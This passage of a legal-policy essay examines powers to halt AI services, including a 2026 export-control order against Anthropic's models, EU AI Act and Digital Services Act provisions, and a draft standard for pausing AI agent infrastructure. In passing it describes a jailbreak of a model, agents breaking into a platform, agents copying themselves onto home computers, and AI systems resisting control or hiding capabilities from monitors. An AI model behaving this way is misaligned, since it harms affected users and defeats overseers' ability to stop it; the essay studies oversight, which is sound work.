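In 2024 LaLiga, Spain's top football league, and several internet providers asked a commercial court in Barcelona for permission to block specific domain names. Some of the providers had a commercial interest in the broadcasts. The court granted the request on 18 December 2024 in a seven-page judgment. Techdirt's *Spain's Internet Blocks Have A Flimsy Legal Basis* (2026) quotes an analysis in which the Computer & Communications Industry Association says LaLiga has treated the judgment as permission to choose more addresses to block. No court or technical expert checks an address before LaLiga adds it.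 The lists are secret, and the owner of a wrongly blocked site has no way to appeal.

Many websites can share one numerical internet address, so a block aimed at a pirate stream may also take down a pharmacy's site. The CCIA, which represents technology companies, says the blocks have cut access to tens of thousands of legitimate websites, including payment providers and a health service. Some of its members would gain from narrower blocking, so its figures deserve some caution. But the same problem arose in *Kharitonov*, the Strasbourg case about a shared address.

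Spain's blocks enforce copyright for a private league and are not government shutdowns, but a judge approving a shutdown would face some of the same problems. The CCIA says that the Barcelona case involved no rigorous legal contest and that the court did not seriously examine proportionality. A duty judge who takes a late-night call from the police will also hear only one side. She could appoint a lawyer to argue for the people about to lose their connection. She could also limit her approval to named networks, streets and hours, so that the police would need her approval again to add another district.

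### Orders that nobody issued

Defenders of the safeguards can reply that this evidence is one-sided. Shutdowns that break the rules end up in petitions or databases, but nobody hears when a home secretary decides against a shutdown because she would have to publish her reasons. York describes a rise in the worldwide total to a record in 2025, but the total might have been even higher without rules and court rulings. Access Now's yearly count for India fell from more than 100 in 2023 to 65 in 2025. The 2024 Rules may have contributed to the fall, though the violence in Manipur had also pushed up the 2023 figure.

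The rules may also make shutdowns smaller without preventing them. Schiller reported that Indian authorities did not order shutdowns for areas smaller than a district, but the July orders in Delhi covered only about seven square kilometres. Officials may have kept the area small because the Supreme Court and the 2024 Rules require them to define it. They may also take more care in the capital, where a wider shutdown would disconnect many civil servants and journalists.

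Government files probably contain better evidence of deterrence. The October shutdown began with a request from the Delhi Police, and home departments elsewhere presumably receive similar requests. They could publish how many they receive, refuse and narrow each year. More refusals after November 2024 would suggest that the new Rules had an effect. Fewer requests might suggest the same, since police who expect a refusal may stop asking, but a researcher would have to check whether there had simply been fewer riots.

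Phone companies could also help, because they know when an official has dropped a demand after being asked for a written order. Vodafone already publishes an account of the shutdowns it has faced, which Media Defence lists among its resources. Vodafone could add the dropped demands to that account.

School exams would allow the cleanest comparison, because they recur every year and the temptation to cheat changes little. If West Bengal kept its network on during the exams that followed the Biradar ruling, while states that had not lost in court kept shutting theirs down, the ruling would be the most likely explanation.

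## Existing legal powers to halt AI services

Few laws were written to stop AI services, so a government that wants to stop one will probably use a law written for another purpose. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Access returned on 1 July, before any court had ruled on the order.

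### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received the order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5.21 pm on a Friday. It covered two models: Mythos 5, which Anthropic had kept from wide release because of its hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

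Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. A court assessing such an order should consider its effect as well as its wording. If the official knows that the company cannot separate the people he names from everyone else, he is in practice ordering a complete withdrawal.

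Anthropic's other models kept working, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In this respect the order resembled a platform block more than a blanket shutdown, since customers could switch to an older model or to a competitor. Some still lost a model they could not easily replace. A former White House cyber official told Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that companies with early access to Mythos had been using it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5.

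The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed a set of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls stayed in place for all other organisations. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

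### The reasons for the order

The government did not publish the letter, the reasons for it or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The public learned of the order from Anthropic, and of its wording from journalists who had seen a copy. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary.

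David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could jailbreak Fable 5 (get round its safeguards). According to Sacks, the jailbreak gave access to something with the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

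Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Its statement does not mention any request to fix the jailbreak first.

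In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had sought a voluntary pause or repair, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and what would have to change for the department to lift the order. They requested a reply by 26 June. A judge would ask similar questions at the necessity step.

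In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said a letter like this one did not need their approval. An application to export therefore goes through a more thorough process than a ban imposed by such a letter.

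### How the order would fare under a proportionality test

American courts do not apply a proportionality test to export controls. If they did, preventing hostile intelligence services from obtaining a cyber weapon would clearly be a legitimate aim. Suitability would depend on the disputed facts. Withdrawing Anthropic's models would have done very little to stop foreign spies if other public models could do the same work, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. The withdrawal could have been much more effective if Sacks was right about the danger.

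The order looks weaker on necessity. If Sacks's account is true, officials tried a milder measure first, which would count in the government's favour. But the second letter shows that a narrower order was possible. Exempting Anthropic's foreign staff required no new technology, so Lutnick could have done it on the first day. Rozenshtein had warned that banning those employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

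The order also had no end date and set no conditions for lifting it. In the TikTok case, the Conseil d'État expected the French government to look for a milder measure while the block was in force. Commerce met with Anthropic almost every day, and the controls ended in less than three weeks. Officials therefore did much of what the French court would have required, though the letter did not oblige them to.

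### Whether the law covered AI models

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The second, in a regulation, section 744.22(b), lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence because of a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. This notice, known as an "is-informed" letter, takes effect at once. The department has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

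Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, identifies several problems with this basis. Anthropic's customers send requests to the company's servers and get answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that this kind of remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. The regulation is also about specific countries, which makes it an odd basis for a ban that covers people from elsewhere, such as a Canadian lawyer.

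The government has a better argument about the models' output. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes a model's instructions for a cyberattack. He calls the legal framework plausible on its face. But that argument covers only certain answers. Indonesian judges similarly held that a power over unlawful content did not let the government cut off the network in Papua. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

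### Whether a court could have reviewed it

Most people harmed by a US federal agency's decision can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts nearly everything the Commerce Department does under that statute from this review, and from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule.

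A court can then intervene only when an agency has acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*), and this review is much narrower than in the Zimbabwe or Togo rulings on official powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese spinning company unsuccessfully challenged its place on an export blacklist. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the agency must plainly exceed its powers and break a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. Katsas added that judges owe the executive further deference on national security, and quoted an earlier description of *ultra vires* claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

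The federal appeals court for the western states, including California, where Anthropic is based, had gone at least as far a year earlier. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, Judge Ryan Nelson held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing a Commerce Department rule made under the Act. The court staff's summary describes the department's functions under the Act as "in effect, judicially unreviewable".

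Most of the objections to the June order would fail this test. The department's earlier opinions on remote access are not statutory prohibitions, and Katsas doubted that breaching the department's own regulations could satisfy the test. A challenger's best argument probably rested on section 4817. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the process for identifying emerging technologies must "include a notice and comment period", and the department then controls the technology "identified pursuant to" that process. If nobody had identified AI models in this way, the challenger could argue that Commerce had skipped a step Congress required. The government would reply that the same section allows interim controls, and that another clause of the Act lets the secretary take any other necessary action. Katsas had relied on that clause to uphold the blacklist.

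Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims, so a company could also argue that an order punished it for its views or denied it due process. Anthropic had already made a claim of this kind against the Pentagon. After a dispute over military uses of its models, the government had named the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the district court made the government produce its evidence for these measures and remarked, "The record is slim." Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Judge Lin called the measures illegal, though a related appeal was still pending in August. A judge reviewing the export order would have had far less reason to ask for the government's evidence.

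Legion LegalTech sued over the June order eleven days after the models went offline. It claimed in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded the Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). The company planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported, but access returned a week later and Legion dropped the case. Its lawyer said the question had been whether an agency could shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As with the July shutdowns around Jantar Mantar in Delhi, restoring service ended the lawsuit and left the legal question unresolved.

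### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It invites developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" (quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

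The June letter changed what "voluntary" cooperation means in practice. Kessler was asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, and he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. By then, at the government's request, at least one other developer had limited a new model's first release to a small group of partners.

The government reportedly finished the framework in August but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) also called it a de facto licensing system and noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covers. The non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).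 A developer outside the process therefore cannot check in advance what would lead the government to stop a release, a situation the legality requirement in human rights law is supposed to prevent.

According to another Just Security article, courts would immediately block any attempt to impose compulsory approval without statutory authority. That prediction is too confident if the government acts through export controls, because it would then have a statute to cite, and judges could set the decision aside only for a flagrant breach.

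### Powers in the European Union

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 specifically allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As adopted, the Act let the Commission enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

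The Commission may act only where this is "necessary and appropriate", terms the Article does not define. The Commission may ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The Article attaches no such condition to withdrawal, although withdrawal is the harsher measure. A court would probably reduce this difference by applying proportionality, a general principle of EU law.

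Article 93 sets no time limit and does not require the Commission to publish its request. The provider is better protected than Anthropic was. Article 94 gives it the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules, which include a statement of the exact grounds and normally at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, the Commission may act first and hear the provider afterwards. The Commission may also open a structured dialogue and make the provider's promises binding, which could end a dispute like the one over Fable 5 without a withdrawal. The provider can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. A customer would find this much harder, because they would usually have to show that a decision addressed to another company concerns them directly and individually.

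The Digital Services Act of 2022 has stricter safeguards but a weaker power. Article 36 applies in a crisis, defined as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The Commission can then require very large online platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. It can act only on the recommendation of a board of national regulators. The measures must be "strictly necessary, justified and proportionate" and may last up to three months, extendable by up to three more. The Commission must also publish its decision.

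An AI service falls under Article 36 only if the Commission has designated it as one of these platforms or search engines, and a company that sells model access to other businesses might never qualify. The provider also chooses which measures to take. The Commission could tell a chatbot company to stop its product from spreading instructions for making a poison during an attack, but the company could filter the answers instead of shutting down the service.

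Article 51 of the same Act allows a complete cut. If a service keeps breaking the rules and causes serious harm, and the breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety, a national regulator can ask a judge to restrict access to it temporarily. The regulator must first have tried its other powers and given interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The restriction lasts four weeks, and the judge sets the maximum number of extensions. This procedure is close to the prior authorisation that OHCHR recommends for network shutdowns, but the two-week comment period makes it too slow to stop an attack expected the next day.

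### Asking a court to stop a developer

A court can also halt an AI service without an order from a regulator. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to *Claims Journal*, they are suing under California's law against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Four days later, California sued OpenAI. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state blames inadequate safeguards for an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

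A plaintiff who wants something stopped before trial needs a preliminary injunction. In a federal court, as Katsas's judgment sets out, she must show that she is likely to win, that she would probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardship favours her, and that an injunction serves the public interest. California state courts mainly weigh how likely she is to win against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

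The last two parts of the federal test require some balancing. A judge asked to switch off a model would have to consider the hospitals and companies that use it, even though none of them is a party. The test has no separate necessity step, but judges generally try to make an injunction no broader than the harm requires. An order to fix a particular safeguard would therefore be easier to obtain than an order to stop all development.

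The state has an easier task than the nonprofits. Private plaintiffs can sue under the unfair practices law only if they have lost money or property, a requirement that is easier to meet for a past overcharge than for a future catastrophe. Public authorities are exempt from it. If a statute expressly lets a public authority seek an injunction, and the authority shows that it will probably win, California's courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

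### Bills

The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether remote use of a model can count as an export, confirming the authority that Lutnick claimed in June. It would not add a necessity test or a time limit, which his letter also lacked. Because it would amend the Export Control Reform Act, that law's bar on ordinary court review would presumably cover the new power too.

In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under cyber security regulation. As introduced, it would also let a minister give directions to regulated companies if she considers this necessary for national security and proportionate. These are the right tests, but the minister is the first to apply them. A data centre may host a hospital's records as well as an AI model, so a direction covering the whole building could do far more damage than one covering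 only the model.

California's legislature considered this kind of damage in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, and to take into account, when building that capability, the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not specify how to weigh that risk against the danger from the model, and it gave no official a direct power to order a shutdown. Neither Article 93 nor the export rules mention that switching off a model can itself be dangerous.

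### Powers and safeguards

The table leaves out the bills and section 706 of the Communications Act, which does not mention AI services.

| Power | What it requires on necessity | Time limit | Publication | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Unacceptable risk of diversion; no duty to try a milder measure | None | None | Only for flagrant breaches of the statute, or on constitutional grounds |
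| AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | None | No duty in the Article | Afterwards, mainly for the provider |
| Digital Services Act, Article 36 | Strictly necessary, justified and proportionate | Three months, plus up to three more | Commission must publish the decision | Afterwards, mainly for the provider |
| Digital Services Act, Article 51 | Other powers exhausted; serious harm and a crime threatening life or safety | Four weeks, with a maximum number of extensions | Interested parties may comment first | A judge decides beforehand |
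| US preliminary injunction | Likely success and irreparable harm, weighed against hardship and the public interest | Usually until judgment | Court orders are normally public | A judge decides beforehand, with a right of appeal |

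## A legal standard for pausing AI agent infrastructure

Legal powers over AI services apply mainly to models. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other computer systems, also needs somewhere to run, credentials that identify it and often a way to pay. These shared services are agent infrastructure, and a pause order temporarily stops some or all of the agents using a particular part of it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop a system or service. None in force covers the servers agents run on, the processors or the power supply. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who may order a stop, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. The rulings on network shutdowns answer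 some of these questions, but agents differ from networks in ways that affect the test.

### How agents differ from networks

Agents are not legal entities, as Alan Chan and colleagues note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), so they have no rights of their own for a court to weigh. A pause order restricts the people and businesses that use them. Sometimes it restricts free expression, for example when a journalist's agent is gathering documents. More often it restricts the freedom to carry on a trade, which the Indian Supreme Court also applied to the internet in the Kashmir ruling. Courts tend to give governments more room to regulate business than speech. A pause that stops only stock-keeping agents should therefore be easier to justify than a network shutdown of the same length, though few orders will stop only one kind of agent.

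Agents can do damage within minutes, but an operator can stop some of them faster than an official can sign an order. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a control outside the agent's host system that inspects the agent's requests and quarantines the agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary.

In the Kashmir case, the Solicitor General argued that officials could not separate troublemakers from ordinary citizens, but it is sometimes possible to separate harmful AI agents from the rest. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company. An operator could then revoke a harmful agent's credentials and leave the others working. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that identity-based controls reach only agents with compatible credentials, and that people who host their own agents may have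 nobody to issue them. Agents can also copy themselves, split and merge, according to *How to Count AIs*, so investigators who find one harmful agent may not have found them all. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, concerns a single attack involving hundreds of agents.

An agent also has no single off switch. Perez lists six places to halt one: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies usually control these, and halting the agent at one place leaves something running at another. If the model's provider stops answering requests, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the hosting company shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program elsewhere.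 Cutting the electricity may not work either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm. If an agent is stopped after removing a delivery of medicine from one hospital's records but before adding it to another's, staff at both hospitals will have incorrect records.

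Finally, the government may know less about the threat than the companies involved. Police usually know the most about the threat during a riot, but with agents, the developer and the hosting company hold the logs, and officials may know only what those companies choose to tell them. The proof may also be a security flaw that attackers could exploit if the government published it before the operator fixed it.

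### Applying the shutdown test unchanged

The best argument for keeping the ordinary proportionality test is that it already allows for emergencies. The Conseil d'État accepted that France had no milder measure ready on the second day of a riot, and a court could accept a one-hour freeze of agents on much weaker evidence than a one-week freeze. Courts can also consider irreversible harm at the balancing step, since a small chance of many deaths may outweigh a day of lost trade.

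A looser test for AI would also give governments a reason to relabel ordinary shutdowns as AI pauses. Suppose protesters use AI agents on a messaging service to translate and relay their messages. An order to halt every agent on the service would silence many of the protesters, but the government would only have to meet the looser test, not the stricter one for blocking the service itself.

Perez's proposal comes closest to this view, though it draws on administrative law and the history of railway brakes and escalator buttons, not on human rights treaties. An agency could order infrastructure companies to interrupt specified agent activity when necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. The order would have to limit disruption to other users, give reasons, set conditions for resuming service and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. In *AI Kill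 Switches*, an article from a Georgetown University research centre, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) ask officials to look for "the least disruptive intervention mechanism" that would halt the incident, which is close to the necessity step.

The state must normally prove every step of the test, which is difficult in the first hour, when its only evidence may be a phone call from a hosting company. A judge who demanded the kind of evidence available after a week of rioting would make the order useless, but accepting any official's word would mean not really applying the test.

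### A lower threshold for irreversible harm

Those who would lower the threshold argue that wrongly pausing an agent is a less serious mistake than failing to pause a dangerous one. An operator can restart a paused agent the next morning, but nobody can recall an agent that has copied itself onto thousands of home computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that shutting down an AI system is fairly simple while it remains in data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. An official who waits for certainty may therefore lose the chance to act.

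*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle would help states justify restrictions on AI products that could cause irreversible damage. The EU's Court of Justice applied this principle in a 2003 case about genetically modified maize. It accepted that a state may restrict a product when studies cannot settle whether a risk exists, provided that real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises.

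In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes separate responses to accidents and to AI systems that deliberately resist control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, modelled on those that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. For systems that resist, officials would escalate their measures and, in the worst class of cases, shut down power and other critical infrastructure, accepting "catastrophic collateral damage" to prevent an existential outcome.

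*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests similar circuit breakers for markets where agents trade with one another. A breaker might respond to a sudden jump in transactions by slowing a few agents at first, and to a more serious breach by pausing all non-essential activity until someone had analysed the breach. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that existing market law will be a starting point for regulating agent markets.

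British MP Alex Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let ministers take powers to shut down a data centre. They would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational compromise that posed a catastrophic risk, but they could act before a catastrophe occurred.

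This argument is persuasive for short, narrow pauses but much weaker for wide ones, because a pause can also cause irreversible harm. Gruetzemacher accepts that losing power could affect people on life support. The European case also required restrictions to be "non-discriminatory and objective", which rules out acting on a hunch. A minister who fears blame for the next disaster already has reason to overuse pauses, as home secretaries do with network shutdowns.

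### Leaving pauses to operators

Operators can often act before a government has heard of the problem. They hold the logs, control the credentials and can test whether a fix works. But in June 2026, officials issued an order that Anthropic could carry out only by cutting off everyone. In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, Maldonado (2026) argues that the government should have reported the flaw to Anthropic in confidence and given the company a fixed time to repair it. Under this approach, regulators would step in only if the repair failed, and would first consider limiting the dangerous function or restricting who could use it.

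Maldonado also wants the government to show that the same capability is not already available in foreign models or in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If it is available there, the pause pushes users towards systems that no American official can switch off. The pause would then fail the suitability step of the proportionality test.

None of these sources argues that operators should always make the final decision. Maldonado would keep a government power for cases where repair fails or the harm could be catastrophic. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to cutting a rogue system's power if companies refuse to act. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch, as Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

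An operator that pauses its own service usually answers to its customers under their contracts, not to a court applying a proportionality test. It does not have to show that it tried a milder measure first. A hosting company could freeze the accounts of 10,000 small customers because checking them would cost too much, and those customers might have no claim if their contracts let it suspend service for security reasons. Sudanese subscribers got the internet back by suing under their phone contracts, but they would have had no basis to sue if those contracts had allowed the shutdown.

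The opposite danger is that the operator does nothing, because a pause would lose it money and embarrass it. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded, and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them. In 340 of those, someone could have stopped it but did not. Most of the incidents involved things like deepfakes and biased software, and only about a tenth involved agents, so the figures are weak evidence of how a hosting company would behave during an attack.

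Voluntary action also fails when several companies have to act together. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers formed a group to contain it. According to a later review that Perez quotes, the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A payments company that ignores a hosting company's warning can keep a harmful agent funded.

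### A draft standard

The draft below leaves the first response to operators, allows officials to order a short, narrow pause on incomplete evidence, and requires more as the pause becomes longer or wider. It builds partly on the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large AI companies to restrict or shut down their systems after certain incidents. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes a supporter who hopes the new Congress will take up the bill.

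1. Named authority. Only the minister or agency head named in the statute may issue a pause order, and a request backed by a threat counts as an order. Zimbabwe's High Court restored the internet because the wrong minister had cut it off. South Korea lets the head of any central agency request an emergency shutdown, which Perez thinks would hardly work in a real emergency. The rule on threats would stop officials from avoiding the other clauses by calling a demand voluntary.

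2. Threshold. The authority must have reasonable grounds, based on specific evidence, to believe that agents are causing serious harm or will do so within hours, and that operators will not stop it in time. The more lawful agents the order would halt, the stronger the evidence must be. "Reasonable grounds" comes from Sobel's amendment, and the sliding scale from paragraph 133 of the Kashmir ruling. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident to have happened already, so officials might have to wait for the first victims. Yet its definition of an incident includes an AI system hiding a capability from a monitor, even if nobody suffers any harm.

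3. Written alternatives. The order must list the milder measures considered, including combinations of them, with the expected effect of each and the reason for rejecting it. An alternative counts if it would achieve the aim in a real and substantial way. The duty to look for alternatives comes from paragraph 70 of the Kashmir ruling and India's rule 3(4), and the definition of an adequate one from Bilchitz. The written list is an addition. In the first hour, half a page would do.

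4. Scope. The order must identify the agents, the activity and the infrastructure it covers, and tell each company what to stop. If a company cannot separate those agents from others, the authority must justify halting the others too. India's 2024 Rules require a suspension order to define its area and service. The second sentence deals with the problem that made Anthropic withdraw its models from everyone in June. It also reflects the Strasbourg court's ruling in *Kharitonov*.

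5. Essential services. Agents that do essential work for hospitals, emergency services, utilities and basic payments keep running unless they are themselves harmful. Where that is impossible, the operator must bring them to a safe stop or switch to a backup. The Kashmir ruling only told authorities to consider restoring such services, and this clause makes it a duty. The EU's AI Act already requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state". Operators should register these agents beforehand, because an attacker will otherwise claim the exemption during the emergency.

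6. Expiry. The order ends after 72 hours, or sooner if a milder measure becomes available, and the authority must look for one from the start. The duty to keep looking comes from the Conseil d'État's TikTok ruling. The figure of 72 hours is a judgement, chosen to give an operator time to sort through suspicious accounts. India's 15 days would let officials postpone that work for two weeks.

7. Confirmation. The order lapses after 24 hours unless a judge confirms it, having seen the secret evidence and heard a lawyer appointed to argue for the users. India's rules require confirmation of urgent orders within 24 hours, but by the home secretary. The prior approval that OHCHR wants for network shutdowns may be impossible when agents act within minutes.

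8. Publication. The authority must publish the order, its reasons and its legal basis when the pause begins. It may withhold details that would help someone exploit an unrepaired flaw or evade the pause, but it must show the judge why, and publish them once the danger has passed. This adapts the rule on privilege in the Kashmir ruling. Software companies already handle flaws in a similar way, repairing them before they release the details. The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress and notice to users as far as practicable, but no published order.

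9. Independent review. Any operator, user or business that the pause affects may challenge it in court, and the court must rule within five days with help from a technical expert independent of both the government and the developer. The case continues after service returns, and the court may award compensation. Sobel's amendment would let the High Court order compensation. Under the Kill Switch Act, only the company can appeal. It has 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, the Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also go to the D.C. Circuit, but the bill sets the judges no deadline.

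10. Renewal. Only the court may extend a pause. A new order against the same threat on the same infrastructure counts as an extension, and the authority must show what the pause has achieved so far. Manipur's 44 successive orders show why the clause has to cover new orders as well as formal extensions. Perez also asks for a fresh showing of necessity.

These clauses will not work if the companies cannot carry out an order. Perez's incidents involving autonomous systems include 35 where a stop was possible in principle but absent, and in 30 of these the missing element was technical. Only six of the 30 involved software agents; most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. The evidence is thin, but it supports Perez's proposal that companies agree on a plan for who stops what before they deploy an agent. They would also have to check that a command came from the authority, since an attacker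 who could forge one could switch off a competitor or a hospital. As with SOP 303, the American procedure for cutting mobile service, that danger justifies keeping the codes secret, but not the questions used to decide whether a shutdown is necessary.

No official decides when to trigger a circuit breaker, so if the government requires one, a court can apply the test to the rule that sets it off. The rule should state what triggers a halt, which agents it stops and when they restart. Each halt should end automatically within an hour or so unless the named authority orders it to continue.

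### An invented day

Suppose a hosting company runs 500,000 agents, and 1,200 of them are breaking into other companies' accounts. The company has identified the credentials of 960 of these harmful agents. A service tier for new customers holds 30,000 agents, including 1,164 of the harmful ones. Each harmful agent that keeps running for the day causes $50,000 of damage, and each lawful agent that stops costs its user $200.

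| Measure | Harmful agents stopped | Harmful agents missed | Lawful agents halted | Damage by missed agents | Cost to lawful users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the identified credentials | 960 | 240 | 0 | $12.0m | $0 | $12.0m |
| Freeze the tier | 1,164 | 36 | 28,836 | $1.8m | $5.8m | $7.6m |
| Halt all agents | 1,200 | 0 | 498,800 | $0 | $99.8m | $99.8m |

Freezing the tier is cheapest at these prices. If a missed agent caused less than about $28,000 of damage, revoking credentials would be cheaper. The full halt would be cheapest only if a missed agent caused more than about $2.6 million of damage, because it stops 36 more harmful agents than the freeze but costs lawful users $94 million more.

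The figures also show why the threshold should depend on scope. Suppose that in the first hour the company has identified no credentials and is unsure whether there is an attack. Assuming damage and costs build up evenly over the day, freezing the tier for that hour costs about $250,000 if the alarm is false and prevents about $2.4 million of damage if the attack is real. In money terms, the freeze is worth doing if the chance of a real attack is above roughly 10%. A full halt for the same hour would cost lawful users about $4.2 million and prevent at most $2.5 million of damage, so it would cost more than it saved even if the attack were certain.

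### What each version of necessity would choose

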